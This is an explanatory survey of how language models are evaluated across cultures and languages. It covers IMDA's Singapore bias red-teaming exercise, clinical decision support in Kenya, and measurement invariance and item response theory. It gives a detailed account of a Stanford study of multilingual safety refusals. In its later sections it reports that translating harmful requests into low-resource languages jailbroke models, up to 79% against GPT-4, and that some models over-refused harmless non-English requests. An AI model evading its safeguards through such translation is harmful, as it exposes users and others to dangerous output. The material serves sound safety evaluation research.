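This is local-standard scoring, because the formulas are the same for every country and only the list of norms changes. A lower coverage score for Nigeria than for France would mean that the model mentioned fewer of the norms on Nigeria's list. It would not show that the model is worse at Nigerian norms in general, because Nigeria's list may contain more obscure ones. The lists also contain only norms that GPT-4-turbo could produce, so they omit customs absent from its training data, which other models probably get wrong too.

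GPT-4-turbo struggled with questions that only hinted at guidelines it had written itself, so a model that can state a norm when asked can still fail to notice when that norm applies.

Another approach is to let people in each country decide what to test. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's digital development agency, IMDA, describes a late 2024 exercise that did this for social bias. Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's failures. The exercise brought together 54 specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and another 308 people from seven countries took part online. They tested four models with ordinary requests in English and local languages.

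Before the exercise, the specialists voted on which three kinds of bias mattered most in their country. Gender, geography and socio-economic status were each chosen in five of the nine countries. Specialists in India put caste first, and those in South Korea included physical appearance. Because people in Vietnam tend to give more respect to the old, participants there were concerned about prejudice against the young, which a standard American test of bias against older people would miss.

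Recognizing the failures also required local knowledge. One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. Participants from Singapore had listed stereotypes of this kind beforehand, including the idea that Indians drink too much. A grader who did not know these stereotypes could miss that the names reflected them.

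Participants flagged answers they considered biased, and graders decided whether to accept each flag. In the in-person exercise, graders accepted 49.2% of 829 flags in English and 67.2% of 1,380 flags in local languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that participants' language skills affected the results.

The exercise is better evidence of which biases people in each country care about than of which language is safer. The rates measure how often graders agreed with participants who had already seen a problem, not how often the models gave biased answers. Staff connected with IMDA graded the English answers, while a grader from each country's team graded the answers in its local language. IMDA also recommends setting the threshold for harm to match each country's expectations, which makes each verdict more meaningful locally but the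 rates harder to compare.

### Norms, equipment and workflow in clinics

A hospital or clinic that adopts an AI system can have different guidelines, staff, equipment and routines from the places where developers tested it. Only some of these differences change the right answer. A test set can vary the local norm while holding everything else constant.

| What differs | Example | Does the right answer change? |
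|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The recommended first treatment for an infection | Yes |
| Staff and equipment | No specialist or scanner nearby | Often, because the best available step differs |
| Workflow | Clinicians rarely open the advice | No |
| Connectivity | The advice arrives after the patient has left | No, but a right answer may come too late |

Clinicians at Penda Health, a private provider with 16 outpatient facilities in and around Nairobi, use AI Consult, a language model linked to the electronic medical records. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes one version in which a clinician pressed a button and chose one of four prompts. The most detailed prompt asked for feedback on the possible diagnoses, the tests and the treatments that guidelines recommend. Whether the treatment advice is correct depends on which guidelines apply in Kenya,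 so a score on an American medical exam isn't enough to judge it.

The workflow was a separate problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the first version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. Penda reviewed 100 random cases and saw some improvements in care. It also concluded that the tool should step in at important decisions without causing alert fatigue, where people start ignoring warnings because there are too many. A second version followed in January 2025.

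A change like this can affect patients even if the advice stays the same. Suppose correct advice would prevent an error in 10% of visits. If clinicians see the advice in 30% of those visits and always follow it, it prevents errors in 3% of all visits. If they see it in 80%, it prevents errors in 8%. A researcher who compared only patient outcomes could wrongly attribute the smaller benefit to the AI's poor knowledge of Kenyan medicine.

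Staffing, which falls between norms and workflow, can change the right answer. The trial report *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* notes that Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It adds that clinical officers with a three-year diploma often provide primary care in Kenya, and that they may have no senior colleague to consult. "Ask a specialist today" can be useless advice in a clinic staffed this way but good advice in a city hospital, even if doctors in both places agree on ideal care.

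Evaluators can distinguish some of these causes by grading them separately. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 case descriptions written in Kenya. Panels of physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 in 11 areas without knowing who had written it, and they rated accuracy separately from suitability for the local context. A medically accurate answer that relies on an unavailable test can then score well on accuracy but badly on suitability, so a developer can see which problem to fix.

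Case descriptions still leave out the workflow. To study how a system fits into it, researchers have to watch people use the system or compare clinics that have it with clinics that don't. Such evidence is limited, and *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that there is little evidence on safety and contextual suitability in poorly resourced primary care.

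The same distinction applies outside medicine. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries, mainly about law, journalism and education. Interviewees in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and South America said uneven access to devices, training and internet connections limits who can use language models and how well the models work. In parts of Mexico, a whole school may have one computer, so a low rate of successful use there would not be evidence that the model misunderstands Mexican culture.

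### Concepts with no counterpart

Scoring by local standards assumes that people at two sites can answer the same question. *Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian, 2026) argues that for some concepts they cannot. One of its examples is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's effort. It can be translated as "good job", but it also reflects the speakers' relative rank and what one owes the other. A benchmark with "good job" as its only reference answer would give full marks to a model that used it in every situation, including ones where it sounds condescending.

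Their argument has a geometric form. A language model represents each use of a phrase as a point in a space with many dimensions, and all the uses together form a cloud. A translation matches points in one language's cloud to points in the other's. A good match has to meet two conditions:

- The centers of the two clouds correspond, to within a tolerance ε.
- Uses that are close together in one cloud stay close together in the other, in roughly the same order, to within a tolerance δ.

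A pair of concepts is unalignable if every possible match breaks at least one condition:

smallest achievable value of max(center error / ε, order error / δ) > 1

Suppose one match has a center error of half the tolerance but an order error of three times the tolerance. Its value is 3, so it fails. If no other match has a value of 1 or less, the pair is unalignable. Hsieh and Lian expect this to happen when a language marks distinctions that another lacks, such as levels of politeness, or when a word's meaning has changed over the centuries.

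The definition leaves much room for comparison. A pair that fails under strict tolerances can pass under looser ones. A difference in politeness, for example, may be too large for someone writing subtitles but irrelevant to someone checking whether a patient understood a dose. The result also depends on the model that produced the points. Hsieh and Lian limit their claim to certain kinds of concepts and reject the view that translation is impossible in general.

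Hsieh and Lian's evidence is preliminary. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated ten sentences for each of 204 languages. Translation quality varied with language family and the amount of digital text, but not significantly with the writing system. The link with language family fits a theory in which the structure of a language matters, but related languages also often have similar amounts of text. Hsieh and Lian acknowledge that their results do not rule out the simpler explanation that models would improve with more data.

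Even if the strongest version of the argument is right, evaluators lose only one kind of comparison. They can't say that a model handles *xīnkǔ le* better than "good job", because these are not two versions of one question. They can still ask Mandarin speakers whether the model uses the phrase appropriately and compare several models on that. They can also compare languages on arithmetic, doses and other content that carries over. They should avoid a single average that counts a missing counterpart as a wrong answer.

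### Disagreement within a site

A local standard also requires local people to agree with each other. In CREHate, Krippendorff's alpha for people from the same country was between 0.34 and 0.46, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A country's label could come from a vote of five to none or three to two, and both count the same in the accuracy score.

Majority labels are unreliable when local opinion is closely split. Suppose 60% of people at a site would call a comment offensive. A random panel of five has a 68% chance of reaching that verdict by majority vote, and two such panels would give the same label only 57% of the time. If 90% of people found the comment offensive, two panels would agree 98% of the time. A system can therefore lose marks on the first comment because the evaluators happened to recruit a different five people.

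Cultural consensus theory can help check whether a group shares an answer to a question. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes it as an anthropological framework for recovering shared beliefs from patterns of agreement. The theory assumes that if a group shares a set of answers, people who know those answers well will agree with each other, so researchers can look for this agreement without an answer key.

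In a simple version, person i knows the shared answer to a question with probability k_i and otherwise guesses among L options. Two people match if both know the answer, or by luck if at least one is guessing:

P(i and j match) = k_i k_j + (1 − k_i k_j)/L

Two people with k values of 0.8 and 0.6 have a product of 0.48 and are expected to match on 74% of yes-or-no questions. Researchers can also work backward from the matches to k. They measure how often each pair matches over many questions, correct for chance matches, and check whether one value of k per person can reproduce all the results. If it can, the group probably shares one set of answers. The k values also show whose answers to give more weight.

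The test fails when a site contains two groups with different answers. Suppose that, after the correction for luck, persons 1 and 2 agree at 0.7, as do persons 3 and 4, but agreement between the pairs is zero. Then k_1 k_3 = 0, so either k_1 or k_3 must be zero. But k_1 k_2 and k_3 k_4 are both 0.7, so neither can be zero. No single answer key fits both groups, so an evaluator should use a separate one for each. If there is little agreement between any two people, there is no local answer to score against, and it is more honest to report the share of people who would accept the system's answer.

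This requires the same people to answer many questions on one topic. It also assumes that they answer independently, so people who copy each other or repeat an official position could appear to share a belief. Regional samples like the one on Indian customs need particular care, because a majority vote across the country can hide several groups whose members agree with each other.

In the study that MBZUAI describes, researchers used ideas from the theory to compare countries, using models' answers instead of local people's. They asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries, in nine areas such as food, religion and currency. They then measured how many distinct patterns of answers there were and how much the countries resembled each other.

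Some areas varied more between countries than others. House numbers looked similar everywhere, so one answer key could serve many countries. Countries fell into a few large blocs by religion, while nearly every country had its own currency. Food has both local dishes and regional similarities, but all eight models treated it like currency, as if each national cuisine had little in common with neighboring ones.

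For comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine areas by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They placed national dishes near the varied end too, alongside currency, and put convenience foods near the common end. These rankings measure what people expect, not how much countries differ, so they are limited evidence that the models are wrong about food. A direct test would be to ask people in many countries what they eat and compare the pattern in their answers with the pattern in the models'.

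## Testing whether scores in different languages are on the same scale

A model can refuse 90% of harmful requests in both English and Swahili and still have a weaker safeguard in Swahili, if translation made the Swahili requests blunter and so easier to refuse. Better grading can't reveal this, because every grade may be correct. Psychologists and education researchers have long had the same problem with questionnaires and exams used in many countries, and researchers have recently begun to apply their methods to language models.

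### Three levels of comparability

Measurement invariance is the condition that equal scores in two groups mean equal amounts of the thing measured. For a questionnaire, a simple model of one person's answer to one question is:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the questionnaire is meant to measure, such as anxiety. The loading is how strongly the answer changes with the trait, and the intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait value is zero. Researchers usually test for invariance in three steps, each stricter than the last.

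| Level | What must match between groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which trait | Only the structure of the test |
| Metric | The loadings, or how sensitive each question is | Relationships, such as whether anxiety goes with poor sleep |
| Scalar | The intercepts, or each question's zero point | Average scores |

The last step matters because two scales can be equally sensitive but have different zero points, as Celsius and Kelvin do. Thermometers using either scale show a rise of 5 when a room warms by 5 degrees Celsius. But if one room has a Celsius thermometer and another has a Kelvin thermometer, the raw readings don't show which room is warmer.

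The level of invariance needed depends on the comparison. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Volition* needed only metric invariance, because it compared relationships between traits in Germany, New Zealand and Bangladesh. *The Internal–External Locus of Control Short Scale–4 (IE-4)* tested a short questionnaire in Britain and Germany about how much control people feel they have over their lives. A model with equal loadings fitted well, scoring 0.986 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers also required equal intercepts, the index fell to 0.793. By their benchmarks, even a drop of 0.010 is a warning sign. They could therefore compare correlations between the two countries, but a higher British average might have come from the wording.

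Full scalar invariance is hard to achieve. *Revising the self-report strengths and difficulties questionnaire for cross-country comparisons* describes a fallback called partial invariance, in which questions that work differently between countries get separate values in each one. The remaining questions still allow a comparison of averages.

### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. A low score alone is not DIF. If students in one country do worse on every question by the same amount, they may know less mathematics. If they do much worse on one question than their other answers would predict, the problem is more likely to be in the question, perhaps because of a bad translation or an unfamiliar setting.

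Item response theory estimates ability and difficulty together. In a common version, the probability that test-taker j answers question i correctly is:

P(correct) = σ(a_i(θ_j − b_i)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here θ_j is the test-taker's ability, b_i is the question's difficulty, and a_i is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. When a_i = 1, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly. If the question is one unit harder in another language, a test-taker of the same ability has a 50% chance, and that difference is DIF.

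Researchers put different groups on one scale by using anchor items, which are questions they assume to be equally hard for everyone. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, uses as anchors the questions that work similarly across its 125 country-and-language groups. According to the OECD's *Annex A6. Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?*, more than 85% of the mathematics questions kept their international values in 115 of those groups. The worst case was reading in Viet Nam, where 34 of 87 questions needed their own values and the OECD could not establish a strong link to the international scale.

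Deciding which questions show differential item functioning (DIF) takes some judgment. PISA flags a question when a country's answers differ too much from what the international model predicts. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Analysis of Large-scale Item Response Data under Measurement Non-invariance*, note that the cut-off fell from 0.3 in 2015 to 0.12 in 2022, and that the technical reports don't clearly explain why. In some of their simulations, using a cut-off of 0.10 or 0.15 ranked countries no better than ignoring DIF. They also argue that no country is a natural reference for the others, and that a large international test may contain no question that works the same way everywhere.

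### When the test-takers are language models

Translated AI benchmarks contain a lot of differential item functioning (DIF). In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) analyzed about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and on seven language versions of Global-MMLU. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. Among the remaining questions, 48% in MGSM and 32% in Global-MMLU were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the language's overall difficulty. Swahili had the highest rate on Global-MMLU (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM (63%).

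For a model with an even chance of answering a question correctly, the average shift changed that chance by about 22 percentage points, or 38 points among the questions with significant DIF. Difficulty was still more consistent across languages than discrimination, with an average correlation between two languages of about 0.5, compared with 0.1 for discrimination. Within a single language, both were stable across two separate groups of models, so random error doesn't explain why discrimination was less consistent across languages.

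In questionnaire research, shared sensitivity (metric invariance) is supposed to come before a shared zero point, but these tests come closer to having the shared zero point. Model rankings can still hold across languages even if the size of the gap between languages is misleading. When Dhar and colleagues chose half the mathematics problems by their difficulty in one language, the models' scores on that half ranked them much as the full test did in another language, with a correlation of 0.95 on models left out of the estimation. The correlation on Global-MMLU was 0.88.

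Average scores can also change when a test no longer measures quite the same thing. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) examined tests of social bias, which check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. A score of 0.5 means no preference. Ten open models averaged 0.536 on 362 English items, and every model scored closer to 0.5 when the items were translated into each of seven other languages. The drop in Hindi, Korean and Swahili was 0.026 to 0.030, clearly larger than the 0.008 that rewording the English items typically produced.

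The models' preferences on individual items were as far from neutral in Hindi as in English but followed a different pattern, so a lower average in this kind of test is not evidence of less bias. Suppose a model scores 0.7 on two items in English, and 0.7 and 0.3 on their translations. Its average falls from 0.7 to 0.5, though each score is still 0.2 away from neutral. Scores on English items had a correlation of 0.48 with scores on the same items after rewording, but only 0.23 after translation. Random error is unlikely to explain the difference, at least in Hindi and Spanish, where rewording a translated item barely changed its score (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82).

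### A model of refusals in ten languages

In May 2026, researchers at Stanford University applied item response theory to safety. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests written in English and translated into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. They tested 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, producing about 1.9 million responses.

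GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and the researchers converted its grades to safe or unsafe. Two people who each checked 300 responses agreed with GPT-5.2 93% and 97% of the time. That is only 30 responses per language, too few to measure GPT-5.2's error rate in each language.

The Stanford model gives the probability that configuration j responds safely to prompt i in language L:

P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

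| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | How safe the configuration is |
| δ_jL | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) that configuration is in language L |
| β_i | How hard the prompt is to handle safely |
| γ_L | A penalty that applies to every prompt in language L |
| τ_iL | A further penalty for this prompt in language L |
| α_i | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

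The researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero in English, so the other languages' values are differences from English. The last penalty, τ, represents DIF in the model.

Suppose a configuration has θ = 2, a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1, and δ is zero. In English, the chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 0.88. A language penalty of 0.5 lowers it to σ(1.5), or 0.82. If the same prompt has a further penalty of 1.5 in that language, the chance falls to σ(0), or 0.50. The average for the language would show only a small decline, even though the safeguard fails half the time on this prompt.

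These figures depend on discrimination (α), which averaged 2.72 in the study. At that average, the three chances would be 0.996, 0.98 and 0.50, so the general language penalty would hardly matter and the prompt-specific one would matter even more.

### Why the model needs anchors and mostly small penalties

The responses alone can't separate a language penalty from the prompt penalties. If γ rises by some amount in Swahili and every Swahili τ falls by the same amount, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for countries in PISA. Suppose that five prompts have total penalties of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0 in some language. Here are two ways to split them, which fit the data equally well:

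| | Language penalty γ | Prompt penalties τ |
|---|---|---|
| One unusual prompt | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.5 |
| Five unusual prompts | 0.8 | −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, 1.2 |

The first split is simpler, and choosing it requires assuming that most prompts have no penalty of their own. The Stanford researchers make this assumption with a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values of τ close to zero but lets a few be large. If most prompts did change in translation, the prior would favor the wrong split.

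They also chose 40 of the 315 prompts as anchors and held their τ values near zero. These prompts looked relatively stable on Lord's chi-squared, a statistic that is large when a prompt's difficulty and discrimination differ between two languages by more than sampling error would explain.

The standard methods for choosing anchors had failed. One of them starts with all the prompts and repeatedly removes those with DIF. When the researchers excluded prompts that nearly all configurations handled safely or nearly all handled unsafely, this method left no anchors. Without that exclusion, it selected prompts so similar in difficulty that γ and τ were almost impossible to tell apart.

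A similar trade-off exists between γ and δ. Adding 0.3 to both the language penalty and every configuration's δ in that language also leaves the predictions unchanged. The study's estimates of δ average −0.26 outside English, so part of the general effect of language is in δ rather than γ.

### What the Stanford study found

English had the highest rate of unsafe answers overall, although the researchers had expected safety to be worst in low-resource languages. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in any other language. If the least safe language were random, it would have been English for about six of them. The gap was particularly large for xAI's Grok models, whose unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the versions without step-by-step reasoning, it was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

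One possible explanation is that the Grok models did not understand the Bengali requests. A model that asks for a translation gives a safe answer without detecting any harm in the request. The researchers used another language model to find such responses in four languages, then recalculated the unsafe rate without them. They also excluded invalid responses and requests that the developer's software had blocked.

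| Language | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Responses showing that the model had clearly failed to understand the request were most common in Javanese, at about 4% of responses, and removing such failures barely changed the results. But this check can't detect partial misunderstanding. A response counted as genuine if it engaged with the content at all, so a vague answer to a half-understood request would still have counted as safe.

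The answers were also less predictable in low-resource languages. When a configuration received the same request ten times in Javanese, Bengali or Swahili, it more often gave both safe and unsafe answers, so a single run is less informative in those languages. If a model answers a request unsafely one time in five, asking once will miss the problem 80% of the time, while asking ten times will miss it about 11% of the time.

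Large prompt penalties were also most common in low-resource languages. The prompt's own penalty exceeded the size of the language-wide penalty for 44% of the non-anchor prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest penalties were concentrated in requests about physical harms such as theft and weapons. But language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ, so a developer can't predict where large penalties will occur from these alone.

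Translation quality explained even less, about 1%, though poor translations mattered in a few extreme cases. One Bengali translation turned a request about car theft into a question about warming up a car, so part of its very large τ may reflect the changed question rather than a weaker safeguard. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations, and the 40 they rated poor or unintelligible had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good ones.

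The 1% figure may be too low, since it comes from automatic quality scores that correlated only weakly with the native speakers' ratings (0.09 to 0.29). Those ratings also showed almost no overall relationship with τ, but the native speakers found notable problems in only 11% of translations. With so few bad translations, even a strong effect would explain little of the total variation.

The researchers then looked for cultural explanations. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution. Without a similar count for prompts with small values of τ, it is unclear whether 12 in 30 is unusual. The researchers treat culture as only a plausible contributor.

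Refusal was also largely one-dimensional, meaning that configurations that were safer in one of the 18 harm categories tended to be safer in the others. This gives some support to using a single safety score per model within this test.

### How well the model predicts

The researchers tested the model on responses it had not seen. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen safe response as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

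| What the researchers held out | Full model | Model without τ | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the data | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.701 |
| One developer's models | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

The result for a held-out language shows that a configuration's general safety and a prompt's general difficulty carry over between languages. It doesn't support the estimates of τ, because the model has no τ values for a language it wasn't fitted on, and the version without τ did just as well. The simple baselines were also weak, because none of them used the obvious predictor, a prompt's record in the other nine languages.

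The first row is better evidence for τ, since including τ raised the AUC by 0.05. In the last row, the simple baseline predicted better, using only how often the other developers' models had handled the same prompt safely in the same language. The added complexity therefore isn't worthwhile for predicting how a new developer's models will behave, but it does separate possible causes if the anchors are sound.

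### Whether the anchors are stable

Choosing anchors is circular because researchers need a common scale to find the prompts that change between languages, but they need prompts that don't change to build that scale. The Stanford researchers checked their anchors with two older DIF methods that don't need a common scale. The more reliable method found less DIF in the anchors than in the other candidates, with a median score of 20 compared with 52. But it still flagged each anchor in three of the nine languages on average, so the anchors are better than the other candidates but not invariant.

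The researchers also ran simulations in which they knew which prompts had DIF. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that were bad, meaning they had DIF. In the last column, the shifts matched the study's own estimates in size and direction, with 59% making a prompt harder to handle safely and 41% making it easier.

| Prompts with DIF | Bad anchors, random choice | Bad anchors, shifts in both directions equally | Bad anchors, all shifts in one direction | Bad anchors, estimated mix |
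|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| 25% | 25% | 1% | 8% | 9% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 4% | 60% | 27% |

The method works well when few prompts have DIF or when the shifts cancel out. When half the prompts shift in the same direction, it does worse than picking anchors at random, because the shifted prompts look normal. The 59-to-41 split comes from the same anchors that the simulation is meant to test, so the last column is less reassuring than it seems. The researchers acknowledge this and call the result a self-consistency check.

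The true share of prompts with DIF is unknown. Dhar and colleagues found it in 32% of questions on tests of knowledge and 48% of questions on tests of mathematics. If safety prompts are similar, the lower half of the table applies, and much depends on whether the shifts go both ways. They may not, since translation could, for example, make most requests sound more formal. A shift common to every prompt, including the anchors, would not appear in τ. It would look like a property of the language or of the models, and no statistical analysis of the same responses could distinguish it from one.

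### English as the reference

Because δ is fixed at zero in English, θ is a configuration's safety in English, and δ records how that changes in other languages. The researchers, however, describe θ as safety independent of language. They found that 43% of configurations moved by at least ten places when ranked by θ instead of by their overall rate of unsafe answers. Part of that movement could arise because θ reflects safety in English, while the overall rate covers ten languages. Within each language, the two methods gave much more similar rankings.

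The choice of reference language also affects τ. Seven of the nine largest values are for the same car-theft request in seven different languages. When results for a prompt differ from English in almost every other language, the simplest explanation may be that the English version is unusual.

To check how much this matters, the researchers refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference. English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. The ranking of configurations by θ was fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between references. The list of the 100 prompts with the largest penalties changed more, with two references sharing about 55 prompts on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but a developer using the list to decide what to fix would have a noticeably different list if the reference had been Korean.

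Changing the reference in the calculation doesn't change the fact that people wrote all the prompts in English. A request may work best in its original wording, as seems to have happened with the carefully developed requests in ROK-FORTRESS. The Stanford researchers think this is unlikely to explain the English reversal, partly because only some developers' models show it. That argument isn't decisive, because a model that already refuses nearly everything has little room to become safer when translation weakens a request. The researchers also found the reversal on XSafety, a second test with different translations, but its prompts were written in English too.

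### Whether tools built for people suit models

The study tested 61 configurations of 16 language models from five developers. Two configurations of the same model differed in θ by only 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for different models with similar unsafe rates, so the effective sample size is closer to 16 than 61. When the researchers refitted the statistical model with one configuration of each language model, 6 of the 16 were least safe in English, almost the same share as before, and the rankings barely changed. The repeated configurations therefore did not create the reversal, but the finding may not extend beyond these five developers or to open models, which behaved differently from closed ones in Korean on the plain requests in ROK-FORTRESS.

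The groups also differ from those in an ordinary DIF study, where different people take the French and German versions and researchers compare people of equal ability. Here the same AI models take every version. Dhar and colleagues point out that matching on ability is then poorly defined, because the language changes how well a model performs. The Stanford model handles this by giving each configuration its own δ in each language, which introduces the trade-off between δ and γ.

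A further assumption is metric invariance, meaning that each prompt has the same discrimination, α, in every language. The evidence is against it. Discrimination hardly carried over between languages in the tests that Dhar and colleagues analyzed, although those covered knowledge and mathematics, not refusals. The Stanford team also checked for non-uniform DIF, in which the gap between languages depends on how safe the configuration is, as happens when α differs. On average, the check flagged a prompt outside the anchor set in 5.6 of nine languages. Some of those differences may be small, because even slight ones are detectable with a large number of responses. Where they are large, a single τ can't describe the prompt, because the penalty for a very safe model would differ from the penalty for a less safe one.

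## Whether safety refusals still weaken outside English

In the Stanford study, English had the highest rate of unsafe answers. Researchers who used the same harmful requests in 2023 found the opposite, as did several studies from 2026. The results conflict partly because the studies tested different models and languages, and partly because they counted the answers differently.

### The findings of 2023

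*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced MultiJail, a safety test translated by native speakers. Harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. XSafety, also from 2023, covered 14 kinds of safety issue in ten languages. Its developers tested four models, and all of them gave significantly more unsafe answers outside English.

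*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported the best-known figure, a 79% attack success rate for requests translated into low-resource languages, and much lower rates for other languages. The 79% counts a request as successful if GPT-4 complied in any one of four low-resource languages. The highest rate for a single language was 53%, in Zulu.

### Newer results in both directions

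Lee and colleagues, who built ROK-FORTRESS, repeated MultiJail on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. They collected two answers to each request from each model in each of ten languages, for a total of 81,900 answers. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rates of unsafe answers in low-resource and high-resource languages (including English) differed by no more than about one percentage point.

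That is a large change from a threefold difference, but MultiJail may have become too easy a test to reveal a gap. Its requests are short and plain, and they have been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train their models on similar ones.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) has newer requests and compares scores in English with scores on a full sample in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both. The other 12 models averaged 0.03 lower on the full sample, though three of them scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. The full sample includes the English requests, so these differences understate the gap between English and the other three languages. If each language counts equally, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 0.49 in the other three, 0.16 below its English score.

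*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) also found that translating single requests into four African languages had little effect on five families of commercial models.

Other studies still find large gaps. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes a test of ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages, with more than 210,000 answers. The rate of unsafe answers was about 20 to 25 percentage points higher in the low-resource languages for the worst-affected group of models, about 15 points higher for another group and 6 to 9 points higher for a third. A fourth group's gap was below 6 points because its rate was high in every language.

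Welo Data also found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90% higher in African languages of the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the unsafe rate were 20% in an Indo-European language, it would be about 29 to 32% in these African languages. The company sells multilingual evaluation services and doesn't name the ten models in its account.

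*LSR* (2026) tested models in four West African languages and found an even larger drop in refusals. The models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55% in the other languages.

A literature review can't yet settle whether safety refusals still weaken outside English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and concludes that the gap persists, but some of its evidence, the 79% figure for GPT-4 and the threefold difference on MultiJail, describes models from 2023.

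### Different models and languages

Several of the studies that find a gap used small open models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in five other languages (9.3%). Each language had only five to eight unsafe answers, too few to tell which was worst. Even a true English rate of 5% could produce no unsafe answers in 75 attempts, so the real gap may be smaller than the measured one.

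Models of similar size can also fail in different ways. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in English and 11 other languages. One model refused 94% of a set of harmful requests in English but only 74% in Turkish, and its refusal rate was significantly lower than in English in nine of the 11 languages. The other refused harmful requests about as often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A single score that combined both kinds of error could make the two models look alike.

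*PowerBench* (2026) tested 22 models in eight languages on requests that would shift power from one party to another. Different models refused most often in different languages, so the pattern depends more on how developers trained each model than on the languages themselves. A result for Swahili from one set of models may therefore not apply to another set.

Results also depend on which languages are tested. MultiJail's low-resource languages are Bengali, Javanese and Swahili, each with tens of millions of speakers or more. Igala, one of the languages in *LSR*, has about two million. A model's training data could include plenty of Bengali and almost no Igala, so the small gaps on MultiJail are weak evidence about refusals in Igala.

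*LSR* also differs from a translated test because its requests in West African languages use phrasing and situations a native speaker might choose. Choi and colleagues found that locally adapted requests succeeded more often than translations in the same language. Some of the drop in *LSR* could therefore come from the cultural setting rather than the language.

### Answers that are neither refusals nor help

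A model that misunderstands a harmful request may give an irrelevant answer. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that harmful requests in low-resource languages drew more harmful answers and more irrelevant ones. How researchers count the irrelevant answers can change which languages appear safer.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English, refuses 85 and gives a harmful answer to 15. In language B, it refuses 60, gives a harmful answer to 10 and misunderstands 30.

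| Invented example | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 15% |
| B, misunderstandings counted as refusals | 90% | 10% |
| B, misunderstandings counted as neither | 60% | 10% |
| B, misunderstandings left out | 86% | 14% |

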